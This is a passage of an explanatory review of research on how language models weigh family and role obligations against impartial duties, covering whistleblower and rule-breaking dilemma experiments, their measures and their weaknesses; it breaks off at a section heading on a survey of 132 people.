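# How language models judge conflicts between duties to family or role and impartial duties

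## What these dilemmas set against each other and how answers are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to what users type. People ask them about personal problems as well as homework and computer code. Many of these problems involve family, such as whether to report a brother to the police, marry the person one's parents picked, or turn down a job abroad because a mother needs care. Researchers now give models similar dilemmas under controlled conditions and record the answers. Much of this research tests the suspicion that models systematically prefer answers based on general rules or individual rights to answers based on relationships.

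Moral philosophers have long discussed the conflict behind these dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Special Obligations* contrasts obligations to particular people, such as friends, relatives, colleagues and those to whom one has made a promise, with "natural duties", which everyone owes to every person simply as a person. Common sense accepts both kinds, but they can conflict.

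### One fraud, several duties

Suppose a woman keeps the books at the company where her father runs a department, and she discovers that he has used fake vendor slips to pad the department's travel budget by $20,000. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour reporting a wrongdoer. Its expense-fraud scenarios have four levels of severity, and a fraud of this size is at the most serious level.

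The daughter has a kin obligation, a duty she owes her father because he is family. She never agreed to it. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) suggest that kinship may bring such involuntary obligations in a way that other ties do not. The duty of a child, including a grown child, to a parent is usually called filial duty. It might require her to warn her father before she does anything else, to help him repay the money, or to keep quiet.

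As the bookkeeper, she also has a role obligation, a duty that comes with a position. Soldiers and doctors have such duties too. Simmons (2012), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, quotes the philosopher Michael Hardimon's definition, which says that the role's function fixes what the duty requires and that the duty gets its moral force from the role. How a role changes what a person should do is disputed. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, describes three possibilities: the role may add to the person's other reasons, replace them with a code of its own, or narrow which reasons the person should consider.

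Kin and role obligations overlap. Moreau's *Morality and Role Obligations* treats the family as an institution, meaning a set of practices that places people in publicly recognised positions. On that view, "daughter" is a role much as "officer" is. Eldest child is a clear example, since in many families the eldest has duties that younger siblings do not.

Her impartial duty is to help stop a serious crime, or at least not to help hide it, whoever the culprit is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person in a bar who knows that somebody has poisoned a neighbour's drink. Anyone in that seat with that knowledge would have to warn the neighbour. Impartiality does not always require reporting, however. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, gives the father's welfare the same weight as anyone else's and might still advise silence if reporting him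 would do more harm than good. Experimenters generally treat reporting as the impartial answer, which is reasonable for grave crimes but less obviously so for a $20 overstatement on a receipt.

An autonomy-based answer starts from the daughter's right to decide about her own life, even against her family's wishes. In the fraud case, this means that her relatives may not decide for her whether she keeps the secret, but it leaves open what she should decide. A relational answer gives decisive weight to the relationship, for instance by advising her to stand by her father because he is her father.

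### Why personal choice is a separate matter

Autonomy matters much more in a dilemma from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which audits the advice that three chatbots give to users from different countries. A second-year student hates the degree their parents chose and is failing it. The parents have spent their savings and taken out loans to pay for it, and they say they will be devastated and the community will humiliate the family if the student leaves. The student wants to pursue something else and asks what to do.

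The student's claim is a personal right held against the family. Nobody outside the family has a stake in the outcome, no crime has occurred, and no rule that binds everyone equally requires the student to leave. Strict impartiality might even favour staying, because an adviser who counted everyone's interests equally would have to count the parents' debts and distress in full.

The two ideas have a common root in Kant's ethics. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) explains that, for Kant, people owe respect to everyone alike because each person can govern himself or herself. So the parents' duty to respect their child's choice may itself be impartial. But this concerns where the right comes from, and it does not bring a stranger's interest into the student's decision.

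Autonomy does not always favour leaving, either. According to the same entry, autonomous people act on considerations that are in some sense their own, and on several influential theories a consideration is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection. A student who thinks it over and comes to share the parents' hopes can therefore stay in the course autonomously. "Stay, if this is something you want too" is an autonomy-based answer, while "stay, because you owe it to them" is a relational one. A researcher who records only whether the model recommended staying will miss this difference.

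People also disagree about which choices are personal. Developmental psychologists speak of a "personal domain". In *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it as behaviour that does not affect other people's interests and that no formal or informal norm governs, such as choosing one's friends. They note that its scope differs between cultures. In the traditional Chinese understanding of filial piety that Moreau describes, even adult children must obey their parents on all important matters while their parents are alive, so the choice of a degree would fall outside the personal domain.

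A model could therefore apply impartial rules strictly and still defer to parents, advising the daughter to report the fraud and the student to finish the degree. It could also advise the daughter to protect her father and the student to leave the course. Evidence of how a model answers one kind of dilemma does not establish how it answers the other.

### Shielding a relative and helping one

Family loyalty can conflict with an impartial rule in two ways. In the whistleblower's dilemma, a person must choose between reporting wrongdoing and staying loyal to the wrongdoer, like the daughter who stays silent to shield a relative. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) begins with the second kind of conflict, in which a person would break a rule to help a relative. A law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for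 his own sick child.

In the smuggling case, a parent breaks the rule to help a relative who is innocent and in need. In the fraud case, the relative is the offender, and the daughter only has to do nothing to be loyal. Silence about a fraud also leaves its victims without a remedy and may allow more harm, whereas smuggling one course of medicine may hurt nobody in particular. A person or a model could consistently hold that love justifies the smuggling but not the silence. Answers about shielding a guilty relative are therefore weak evidence about helping an innocent one, even though a researcher might classify both as "loyalty to family".

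Lange (2022) draws a further distinction, which applies to both, between cases where people *may* favour those close to them and cases where they *must*. A model's "yes" to the question "Is it right to report it?" is consistent with the view that a daughter who cannot bring herself to report it is blameless.

### How researchers put the question

The experiments fall into three broad groups. Some concern reporting a relative or friend. Others set a family's wishes against a personal choice about study, work or marriage. The rest involve trade-offs over lives, such as whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail. In many of these trade-offs, the person deciding has no tie to anyone in danger, so they test impartiality between strangers unless the researcher adds a relative.

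The form of the question also matters within each of these families. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of a few fixed answers. Kim and colleagues require "Yes" or "No" with a short reason, and they ask three questions about each scene: whether reporting is right, whether people report, and whether the model itself would. Sauter and Schirmer offer two acts, one of which breaks a moral rule. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they use three phrasings of each question, present the two acts in both orders and repeat each version ten times. That gives 60 answers per scene, from which they estimate the probability that the model picks the rule-breaking act. Forced choices are easy to count, but they rule out much of what a sensible friend would suggest, such as talking to the father first or giving him a week to confess.

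In a rating task, the model gives a number, such as how wrong an act is on a scale from one to seven. Ratings capture degrees that a yes-or-no answer would hide. For example, a model might rate both reporting the father and covering for him as fairly wrong. But a rating doesn't commit the model to a course of action, and a small difference between two ratings may never change its advice to a user.

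Asking for open-ended advice comes closest to how people ordinarily use chatbots. Jeripity Venkata's audit ends every dilemma with "What should I do?" and lets the chatbot write freely. Two other language models then score each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), though Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that these judges may be biased. The scale also doesn't separate concern for outsiders from concern for oneself, as the fraud and degree dilemmas do. Advice to report a relative for the sake of outsiders and advice to quit a course for one's own sake both go against the family's wishes, so a judge could place both near the individualist end for different reasons.

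Some researchers also analyse the reasons that models give, often using moral foundations theory, an account of moral psychology associated with Jonathan Haidt. The theory holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions but weigh them differently. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, lists the usual five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists call care and fairness, which protect individuals, "individualizing", and the other three, which protect groups, "binding". Loyalty means standing by one's group, such as a family, team or nation. A standard questionnaire for the theory includes the statement that people should stay loyal to relatives who have done wrong, which is close to the daughter's problem.

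The theory suits the whistleblower's dilemma, where fairness conflicts with loyalty. It fits the student's dilemma less well, because personal choice is not among the five foundations and "individualizing" does not mean "in favour of autonomy". Word counts can also misrepresent an answer. Kim and colleagues match the words in each model's reasons to a published dictionary in which "family" belongs to loyalty, "law" to fairness and "duty" to authority. "Report him, even though he is family" would add to the loyalty count even though it recommends against loyalty. They also ran a trained classifier over the same texts as a check, mainly because longer answers contain more moral words.

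### Changing one fact at a time

A single answer is weak evidence of why a model gave it. If a model tells the daughter to report her father, it may have considered the relationship and judged it less important, or it may not have considered it. Researchers address this by writing two versions of a scene that differ in one fact. In one scene from Sauter and Schirmer, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In the second version the hostages are "your family", but the choice is still between killing the leader and refusing to.

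The measure is a subtraction:

shift = P(kill the leader | family) − P(kill the leader | strangers)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model chose to kill the leader in 24 of 60 answers when the hostages were strangers and in 33 of 60 when they were family. The probabilities would be 0.40 and 0.55, a shift of 0.15. A positive shift means that closeness between the people in a dilemma made the model more likely to break the rule. A whistleblower experiment uses the same logic, but varies the offender, who may be a stranger in one version and a parent in the next, while the crime stays the same.

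The method depends on changing only how close the relationship is. But the word "parent" may also suggest an older person who depends on the daughter for money or care, and "your family" may suggest children among the captives. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several phrasings for each level of closeness, as Kim and colleagues do, but they cannot remove it entirely.

Researchers can also vary the model. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then use post-training to shape how it answers users. One common method, which Sauter and Schirmer summarise, is reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Other methods train the model directly on people's preferences or use an AI system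 to judge the answers against written principles. If two versions of a model differ only in post-training, a researcher can give both the same dilemma and attribute a difference in their answers to post-training with some confidence.

### What counts as a lean

A description of a model as "impartial" is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect and toward which group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Impartiality* (2002) uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, under which a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members gain or lose. In the entry's example, a professor with five children sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial between the candidates and between her children, and still put her children before everyone else's.

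A claim that a model favours family or impartial duty needs a stated baseline. For example, a model might recommend reporting a stranger's fraud 95 times in 100 and a parent's fraud 80 times in 100. It favours family compared with its own answers about strangers. But if only 50 in 100 people would report a parent in the same scene, the model favours the impartial rule compared with people. Both descriptions are accurate, and two researchers could publish them as opposite findings. The comparison with people depends heavily on who answered and what the researcher asked them, since people may call reporting right and still not expect anyone to do it.

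The third comparison is with a moral standard, and it can lead to yet another verdict. Someone who thinks a grown child must never inform on a parent will find 80 far too high, while someone who thinks serious fraud must always be reported will find it too low. More data on what models or people say could not settle which of them is right.

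## The view that models put impartial rules before family and friends

On the strongest reading of the evidence, language models predict that people will protect their friends and relatives, but judge what is right by a rule that ignores the relationship. Such a model would be about as firm in telling the bookkeeper to report her father as in telling her to report a stranger.

To support the view that models put impartial rules before family and friends, a researcher has to show that the relationship affects some of a model's answers but has little effect on its judgment of what to do. High rates of recommending that people report relatives and friends are not enough by themselves. A model might recommend reporting everyone because its training data contained no evidence that family matters to people, in which case its answers would result from missing information rather than a preference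 for rules.

### The whistleblower experiment

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the source of the $20,000 fraud in the bookkeeper's case, comes closest to showing this. Kim and colleagues wrote a template with three blanks. In its main form, someone witnesses a crime, "and the person involved happens to be" a stranger, a neighbour, a best friend, a parent or somebody else. This is followed by a question about reporting the crime.

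One blank holds the crime, which is an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway, and the worst is a beating that leaves the victim with fractures. The frauds involve padded expenses, which grow tenfold at each level, from $20 to $20,000. In the mildest burglary, someone slips through an open back door and takes a few small goods. In the worst, someone cuts through a security gate and clears out the stockrooms. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, helped write the scenarios, and the researchers checked them by hand.

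The blank for closeness also has four levels: stranger, acquaintance, friend and family. Each level has three wordings, so "family" may appear as a parent, a sibling, or a son or daughter. The last blank holds one of the three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?"

Kim and colleagues used 1,296 prompts, 432 for each of three questions. Each question covers 16 pairings of crime severity with closeness of relationship, and each pairing has 27 prompts, which combine three crimes, three descriptions of each crime and three wordings of each relationship. They tested six models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They report three runs of every prompt in their main text but only one in their appendix. This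 discrepancy hardly matters for the large differences in the results, but it leaves unclear how much of any small difference is due to chance.

### How the reporting ratio works

The experiment's basic measure is the reporting ratio. For each pairing of severity and closeness under each question, Kim and colleagues score an answer as 1 if it favours reporting and 0 if it does not, and then take the average:

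reporting ratio = answers that favour reporting ÷ all answers in the group

In this invented example, a researcher gives one model 27 prompts asking whether it is right to report the most serious crimes when the offender is family. Nine prompts describe assaults, nine burglaries and nine frauds. The answer is yes for all nine assaults, eight burglaries and six frauds, so the reporting ratio is 23 ÷ 27, or about 0.85. If the answer were yes for all 27 prompts about strangers, the ratio there would be 1.00, and the family tie would have lowered the ratio by about 0.15.

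A single answer changes the ratio by almost 0.04, so small gaps between two ratios mean little. The average can also hide differences between crimes. In the invented example, most of the drop comes from fraud, where the model said yes in only two thirds of the cases, while the family tie made no difference for assault.

### What the six models answered

When the models were asked whether reporting is right, the median of the 16 ratios was above 0.9 for every model. Their own decisions also averaged above 0.9. Their predictions about people averaged only around 0.5, and those ratios varied widely with the severity of the crime and the closeness of the offender.

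Kim and colleagues illustrate the contrast with o3-mini's answers about a burglar who turns out to be a best friend. The model answered that reporting the burglary is right, and added, "Personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act when witnessing criminal activity." But when asked whether people do report it, o3-mini answered no, because loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend may override the impulse to do so.

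This is the best evidence for the view, because it rules out ignorance of friendship's pull as the explanation. The model can describe that pull in some detail when asked about other people, but when asked what is right, it mentions the friendship only to dismiss it. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Kim and colleagues conclude that model decisions favour "abstract rules over the social sensitivity found in their internal modeling". They suspect that post-training contributes, and compared differently trained versions of an open model to look for its effect.

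The models' reasons follow the same pattern. Kim and colleagues measured what share of the moral words in each answer related to loyalty. The share was generally higher when the offender had a closer relationship to the witness and lower when the crime was worse. Both effects were stronger in the models' predictions about people than in their judgments of rightness or their own decisions.

These shares are based on very few words. The average answer contained fewer than six words from the moral dictionary, including less than one loyalty word. In o3-mini's prediction about the burglar, the loyalty share of 0.67 comes from two loyalty words, "loyalty" and "betraying", and one authority word, "illegal". The dictionary also classifies some words oddly. It puts "betraying" under loyalty but "betrayal" under fairness, and it counts "company" as loyalty, which is a problem in an experiment about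 expense fraud. A second analysis with a trained classifier gave similar results, so the overall pattern is probably sound even though the individual scores are crude.

The claim that closeness has hardly any effect is weaker than the headline figures suggest. In all six models and under all three questions, the reporting ratio fell as the offender moved from stranger to family member. Kim and colleagues nonetheless call the influence of relationships on judgments of rightness negligible because the medians are high. But only four of the 16 ratios concern family, so all four could be as low as 0.5 without pulling the median below 0.9 if the other twelve were high.

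The average is more informative, but it is still consistent with lower ratios for family members. If the other twelve ratios were all 1.00, the four family ratios could average 0.60 and the overall average would still be 0.90, because (12 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.60) ÷ 16 = 0.90. The real family average is probably higher, since trivial crimes must account for part of the shortfall. The results therefore strongly support the claim that these models usually favour reporting, whoever the offender is, but not the claim that the offender's identity makes no difference.

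A model's answers about what is right may differ from its answers about what people do. That difference alone doesn't show that the model gives family less weight than people give it, because people's own answers often differ in the same way.

### Whose relative the offender is

A more serious problem is that the question "Do you report it?" leaves unclear who "you" is. In the main template, the offender is the parent or best friend of "someone" who witnesses the crime, and the model isn't told its own relation to either of them. If "you" is an outsider who has heard about the crime, then it has no family obligation to weigh, and under almost any moral outlook it should usually report it. The near-ceiling reporting ratios for the models' own decisions might then reflect a missing family tie rather than a low regard for family.

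The models did not read the question entirely this way, because their decisions still shifted somewhat with how close the relationship was. Some of them presumably answered as if they were the witness at least sometimes, but nobody can tell from a yes or no answer which reading produced it.

DeepSeek-V3.1's results are a further reason to doubt that the question about a model's own decision made sense for every model. It returned usable answers to more than 99% of prompts about rightness and about people's behaviour, but to only about 82% of those about its own decision. Kim and colleagues attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but these should affect all three questions about equally. Some of the unusable answers may have been objections that a program cannot witness a burglary or call the police.

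The wording is ambiguous in other ways. "The person involved" in a beating could be the victim, and a daughter who reports an attack on her father is hardly being disloyal to him. Kim and colleagues also used two rewordings that avoid this problem by saying "the person responsible" or "the one responsible", but these leave out the witness. In the burglary example, someone is breaking into a home and the one responsible is "their best friend". Read literally, "their" could refer only to the burglar or a resident. The model o3-mini assumed there was a witness, as a reader probably would, but the experiment is meant to vary the witness's relationship to the culprit, so that relationship should not depend on a guess.

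Other researchers have avoided some of these difficulties by asking the question differently. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 workshop abstract, describes an experiment with the same number of scenarios and the same levels of severity and closeness. One of its questions is "Would you advise them to report it?", which leaves the family tie with the witness and makes the model an adviser, a role it really has. According to the abstract, models favoured reporting more often when they answered for themselves than when they predicted what people would do, but it gives no separate rate for advice.

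The advice audit by Jeripity Venkata goes further by having the user describe a dilemma about their own family. The user has found out that a close family member is doing serious, continuing harm to people outside the family. Reporting would stop the harm, but it would also ruin the relative's life and shame the whole family. The wording is not neutral, because the user adds that silence would make them complicit.

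### Crimes with an expected answer

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios create a clear expectation that the witness should report. Few people would deny that it is generally right to report a beating that breaks someone's bones. A model's answers can support that rule and still show considerable sympathy for a mother who cannot bring herself to turn in her son. The experiment therefore tests family loyalty where the case for it is weakest. The scenario with the $20 receipt is a better test because reporting is less clearly right.

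The prompts also describe the crime in detail, with pried doors or fabricated slips, but give the relationship only a word or two. No prompt mentions that the father is ill, that he raised the witness alone, that he has promised to repay the money or that he will go to prison. A person who hears "your father" fills in many such facts, while a model may fill in far fewer. The finding might then be only that models give little weight to a bare label, not that they give little weight to a relationship.

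"Yes" always means "report" in this experiment, so a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" could also affect the results. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 settings, separately varying whether the question asked about approval or opposition, which answer came first and how the answers were labelled. Every setting showed at least one bias unrelated to the dilemma's content. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no", while GPT-5.6-Luna favoured affirmative verdicts whatever the labels were, with a bias of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1.

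Biases like these could raise or lower a model's reporting ratio, so a figure of 0.95 is not an exact measure of its moral opinion. But they explain the main contrast poorly. "Yes" means reporting in all three questions, so a steady preference for the word would have raised predictions about people as well. It also would not explain why reporting falls with closeness.

All the prompts are in English, and none specifies a country or community. Kim and colleagues point out that this framing is mainly Western. The expected answer to "Is it right to report it?" might differ in a place where law or custom excuses relatives from informing on each other, and the experiment cannot show whether a model would adjust its answer there.

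### The small check against human judgment

Researchers need people's answers to the same scenarios before they can claim that models favour rules more than people do. Kim and colleagues ran only a pilot, in which four annotators decided whether the case in each of 80 of the scenarios should be reported. All four agreed in 61% of the cases, and they scored 0.53 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The main text describes the annotators as hired, but the ethics statement describes them as members of the research team. Either way, four people are far too few to represent the public.

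Kim and colleagues then compared the annotators' decisions with the models' answers. In the table, the rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of the cases matched the annotators' ordering, with 1 as a perfect match. The average error measures how far the model's reporting rates were from the annotators' rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Rank correlation | Average error |
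|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.976 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.967 | 0.191 |
| o3-mini | 0.953 | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.939 | 0.168 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.938 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.886 | 0.314 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku has the best correlation with the annotators but the worst error, because it ordered the cases almost exactly as they did while its rates of reporting were far from theirs. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, since anyone who thinks a beating is more worth reporting than a shove will produce a similar order.

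Another problem is that Kim and colleagues present the comparison as a test of how well models predict human behaviour, but the annotators decided what *should* happen. Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot measure how closely the models match people without human responses to their scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people and found that many models shifted less than people did when a dilemma involved someone close. This supports the more moderate view that models respond to relationships, but too weakly.

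### Truth over loyalty, but also mercy over justice

An earlier study, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), covers a wider range of situations. It tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas written by two language models. The dilemmas were based on four conflicts taken from the ethicist Rushworth Kidder: truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, and justice against mercy.

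Yuan and colleagues asked models to choose between two actions in each dilemma. They posed each choice in four ways, asking the model either to pick an action or to judge whether one was better than the other, with the actions in both orders. They counted a case as settled only if the model chose the same action all four times, and they excluded nine of the 20 models that answered too inconsistently. Even the most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the same action all four times in only 82.7% of the dilemmas.

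In the settled cases, the models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time, which on its face is the strongest figure in favour of the view. The preference was also robust when Yuan and colleagues added good or bad consequences to the actions. For most models, it changed less than any other preference.

One of the dilemmas shows why the number should be interpreted carefully. A woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. The "truth" action is to confront him and urge him to tell his wife, and the "loyalty" action is to keep his secret. Many loving sisters would confront him and see this as supporting him. The model cannot choose to tell the wife directly, which would be the real counterpart of reporting a relative. A model that chooses "truth" here rejects secrecy but does not clearly put an impartial duty before the brother.

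Yuan and colleagues also define loyalty broadly, as commitment to a person, an organisation or a set of ideas. Family is only one of the dataset's 23 domains, which include the military, finance and sports. Refusing to lie for an employer therefore counts toward the 93.48% just as much as refusing to lie for a sister.

The other results fit the view less well. Yuan and colleagues define justice as enforcing norms even-handedly, regardless of personal circumstances, and mercy as attending to individual needs case by case and being kind where possible, even to those who have broken the rules. A model that put impartial rules first should choose justice, but according to the results section, the models chose mercy in 68.49% of settled cases. Yuan and colleagues give the same percentage for justice in their summary, so one of the two statements must be wrong. If the results section is correct,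 models that side with the truth against a friend also tend to treat an offender leniently, and a general preference for rules cannot explain both.

Models chose the community over the individual in 72.37% of settled cases. Yuan and colleagues describe this conflict as one between the rights of individuals and the needs of a group or its majority. The result is the opposite of what one would expect if models favoured personal rights over group ties. Its implications for impartiality are less clear, because the percentage combines dilemmas about different kinds of group. Choosing the community may reflect equal concern for everyone if the community is the general public, but it may reflect loyalty to particular people if the community is a village or an extended family.

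A preference for honesty could explain the truth-over-loyalty result without any broader preference for impartial rules. Developers work hard to train their models to be truthful, and that training will affect how models judge a dilemma in which loyalty involves a secret or a lie. The bookkeeper could be loyal without lying, by staying silent, so evidence about honesty applies only partly to her case.

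The 93.48% figure also measures only a default preference, which is easy to override. When Yuan and colleagues told the models which of the two values mattered more, the models followed the instruction almost perfectly for truth versus loyalty, but only about 60% of the time for individual versus community. A user who explains that loyalty comes first in her family may therefore get very different advice from one who only describes the problem.

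### How serious models consider disloyalty

Another way to study the conflict is to test how wrong a model judges disloyalty to be. If it judges disloyalty to be a minor wrong, loyalty is only a weak reason against reporting a relative.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used 116 one-sentence scenes that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each scene describes a violation of one moral foundation, or only of a social custom, and respondents rate it from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the scenes. Kirgis had 21 models from six developers rate them too, subtracted the average human rating from each model's rating, and averaged the differences for each foundation.

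The models differed most from the Americans on loyalty, where their ratings were milder, and OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings. Most models were also milder on authority and sanctity, and stricter on care, fairness and liberty. Within each developer's range, the larger and more capable models were generally further from the human ratings. These results support the view in a way that Kim and colleagues' experiment cannot, because they include a proper human sample and do not rely on a choice between two acts.

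These results are weak evidence about family, however. Kirgis's example of a loyalty scene is an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. A person could mind that very little and still think it monstrous to inform on a brother. The example for authority, in which a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew, is closer to filial duty. Models also judged authority scenes less harshly than people did, which might mean that they give less weight to obedience to parents, but a teenager's curfew is very different from a grown daughter's duty to her father. Kirgis also notes that the study used few models and questions and that all its comparisons depend on one human sample. Kirgis's hypothesis, like the explanation given above for Yuan and colleagues' result, is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

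A newer experiment with the same scenes makes the gap look smaller. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of scenes and asked which was morally worse. They queried the models between January and April 2026. On average across all the pairs, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst kind of breach and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had given the same two answers. Models and people may therefore agree that disloyalty is the least serious of these wrongs, even if, as Kirgis found, models rate it as milder than people do.

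Wasson and colleagues doubt that the averages reflect a real order of values. They divided the scenes into six levels of severity and showed every pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the scenes changed either a model's ranking or how its choices failed to form one. The scenes are also not quite evenly matched, because people rate the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level. A model might put loyalty last simply because its scenes describe milder behaviour. The five models also had to answer without reasoning first, and a model that deliberates might rank the scenes differently.

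A workplace experiment suggests that models may attribute less hostility to disloyalty than people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two groups of people, 867 in all. All judged a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and models both rated the physician who reported more favorably, but they differed on the motives. On six-point scales, people rated the physician who reported as no more helpful than the silent one and 0.66 points more hostile. Every model rated the physician who reported as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did.

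People approve of whistleblowers but are also a little suspicious of them, while models' judgments are mostly approving. A model that treats reporting as simply helpful will readily recommend it. This gives the view some support, but the physician has no family duty to anyone in the story, and Wu and Dreher measured hostile motives rather than disloyalty.

### Whether newer models behave the same way

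The direct evidence on family comes from fairly old models. Kim and colleagues tested six models, and the newest of those with a date in their names is GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. Yuan and colleagues' models are older still. Huang's panel includes more recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but its dilemmas cover topics such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistribution and assisted dying, and do not vary how close the people are.

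Kirgis's finding about capability is only weak evidence that newer models would rate disloyalty as even milder, because the comparison covers only a few models from each developer and the reason for the trend is unknown. If the trend comes from training for honesty, a newer model might be more likely to refuse to lie for a brother but no more likely to report him. Researchers could test this by repeating the whistleblower experiment with an offender from the user's own family and asking the model for advice.

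## The view that models do bend for family, though less than people do

A model might judge that a sister should report her brother, yet still favor breaking a rule to help him. Sauter and Schirmer mostly tested dilemmas about whether to break a rule to help someone. Their results support a milder view, that closeness makes models less likely to follow moral rules but affects them less than it affects people. The evidence that closeness affects models is good, but the evidence that it affects them less than people is much weaker.

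### Ten rules and a change of beneficiary

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes 680 deliberately hard dilemmas based on ten moral rules from Bernard Gert, the philosopher whose analysis of impartiality appeared earlier. Five rules forbid harm: do not kill, cause pain, disable, or deprive anyone of freedom or pleasure. The other five concern trust: do not deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and do your duty. Each dilemma describes a situation in the second person and offers two possible actions. In one dilemma, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her die.

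Sauter and Schirmer kept only dilemmas in which human annotators agreed that exactly one of the two acts broke the rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o then drafted up to three variants of each, which the researchers reviewed by hand. The relational variant makes the person who benefits from the rule-breaking "your brother", "your best friend" or "your own family" instead of a stranger. A second variant spells out the good results of breaking the rule, and a third vividly describes the victims' suffering. The final set has 302 base scenes and 178 relational variants, although the breakdown by rule adds up to 188.

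This design avoids one weakness of the whistleblower experiment, where the offender was related to an unnamed "someone". Here the relative is "yours", so a model that accepts the premise has a personal tie to weigh. But the variants include both friends and family, and the results do not separate them, so they show how models treat closeness in general rather than family obligation in particular.

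### What the shift measures

The contextual preference shift is the probability that a model breaks the rule for someone close minus the probability that it does so for a stranger, as in the hostage example. Sauter and Schirmer average this difference over all the scenes. If a model breaks the rule in 32% of its answers for someone close and in 20% for strangers, its shift is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12.

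The model in this example still follows the rule about two thirds of the time, even for a brother. A rise from 0.45 to 0.57 is also a shift of 0.12, but it changes the model's usual answer. The shift measures how much closeness affects the model's answers, and a user who asks once may not notice it. Sauter and Schirmer count reversals of the usual answer separately.

### How far the models moved

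The 22 models came from six model families and ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, with extended reasoning switched off. In the base scenes, 19 of the 22 favoured the rule, meaning their median probability of breaking it was below one half. Most developers' newer models followed the rules more strictly than their older ones.

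Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when someone close would benefit. Averaging Sauter and Schirmer's figures for each developer on the 108 scenes that had all three variants gives a relational shift of about 0.05. The averages are about 0.06 for vivid suffering and 0.10 for stated good results, so closeness had the smallest effect of the three.

That ranking is weaker evidence of indifference to family than it may seem. The variant about results gives the model an argument for breaking the rule and adds about ten words to the scene, while the relational variant often changes only a noun and adds one or two words on average. A model might respond more to the longer variants because they are more explicit, regardless of how much weight it gives to family.

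Strict models were not noticeably less responsive to closeness than lax ones. When Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average with someone close against its average with strangers, the slope was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.04. A slope of 1 would mean that closeness adds the same amount whatever a model's average with strangers. The result is rough because it covers only 22 models, but it suggests that following rules in general and discounting relationships are separate traits.

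Model size mattered more. Among models whose size is public, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) shifted by 0.031 on average, while the only two with more than 100 billion, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted by an average of 0.107. Developers' choices also seem to matter, because the researchers report that sensitivity to context fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic but rose in newer Llama and DeepSeek models. GPT-5.1 shifted by 0.047 for someone close, and by 0.033 when the researchers let it reason first.

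Some of the average shift may be noise rather than an effect of closeness. Most models start near zero on many scenes, where a random change in their answers can only raise the probability. A control would change a morally irrelevant detail in each scene, such as the town, and measure the shift again. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they have no such control. But they averaged over three phrasings and both orders of the acts, and some models that were decisive in the base scenes reversed their answers in the variants, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

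### The survey of 132 people

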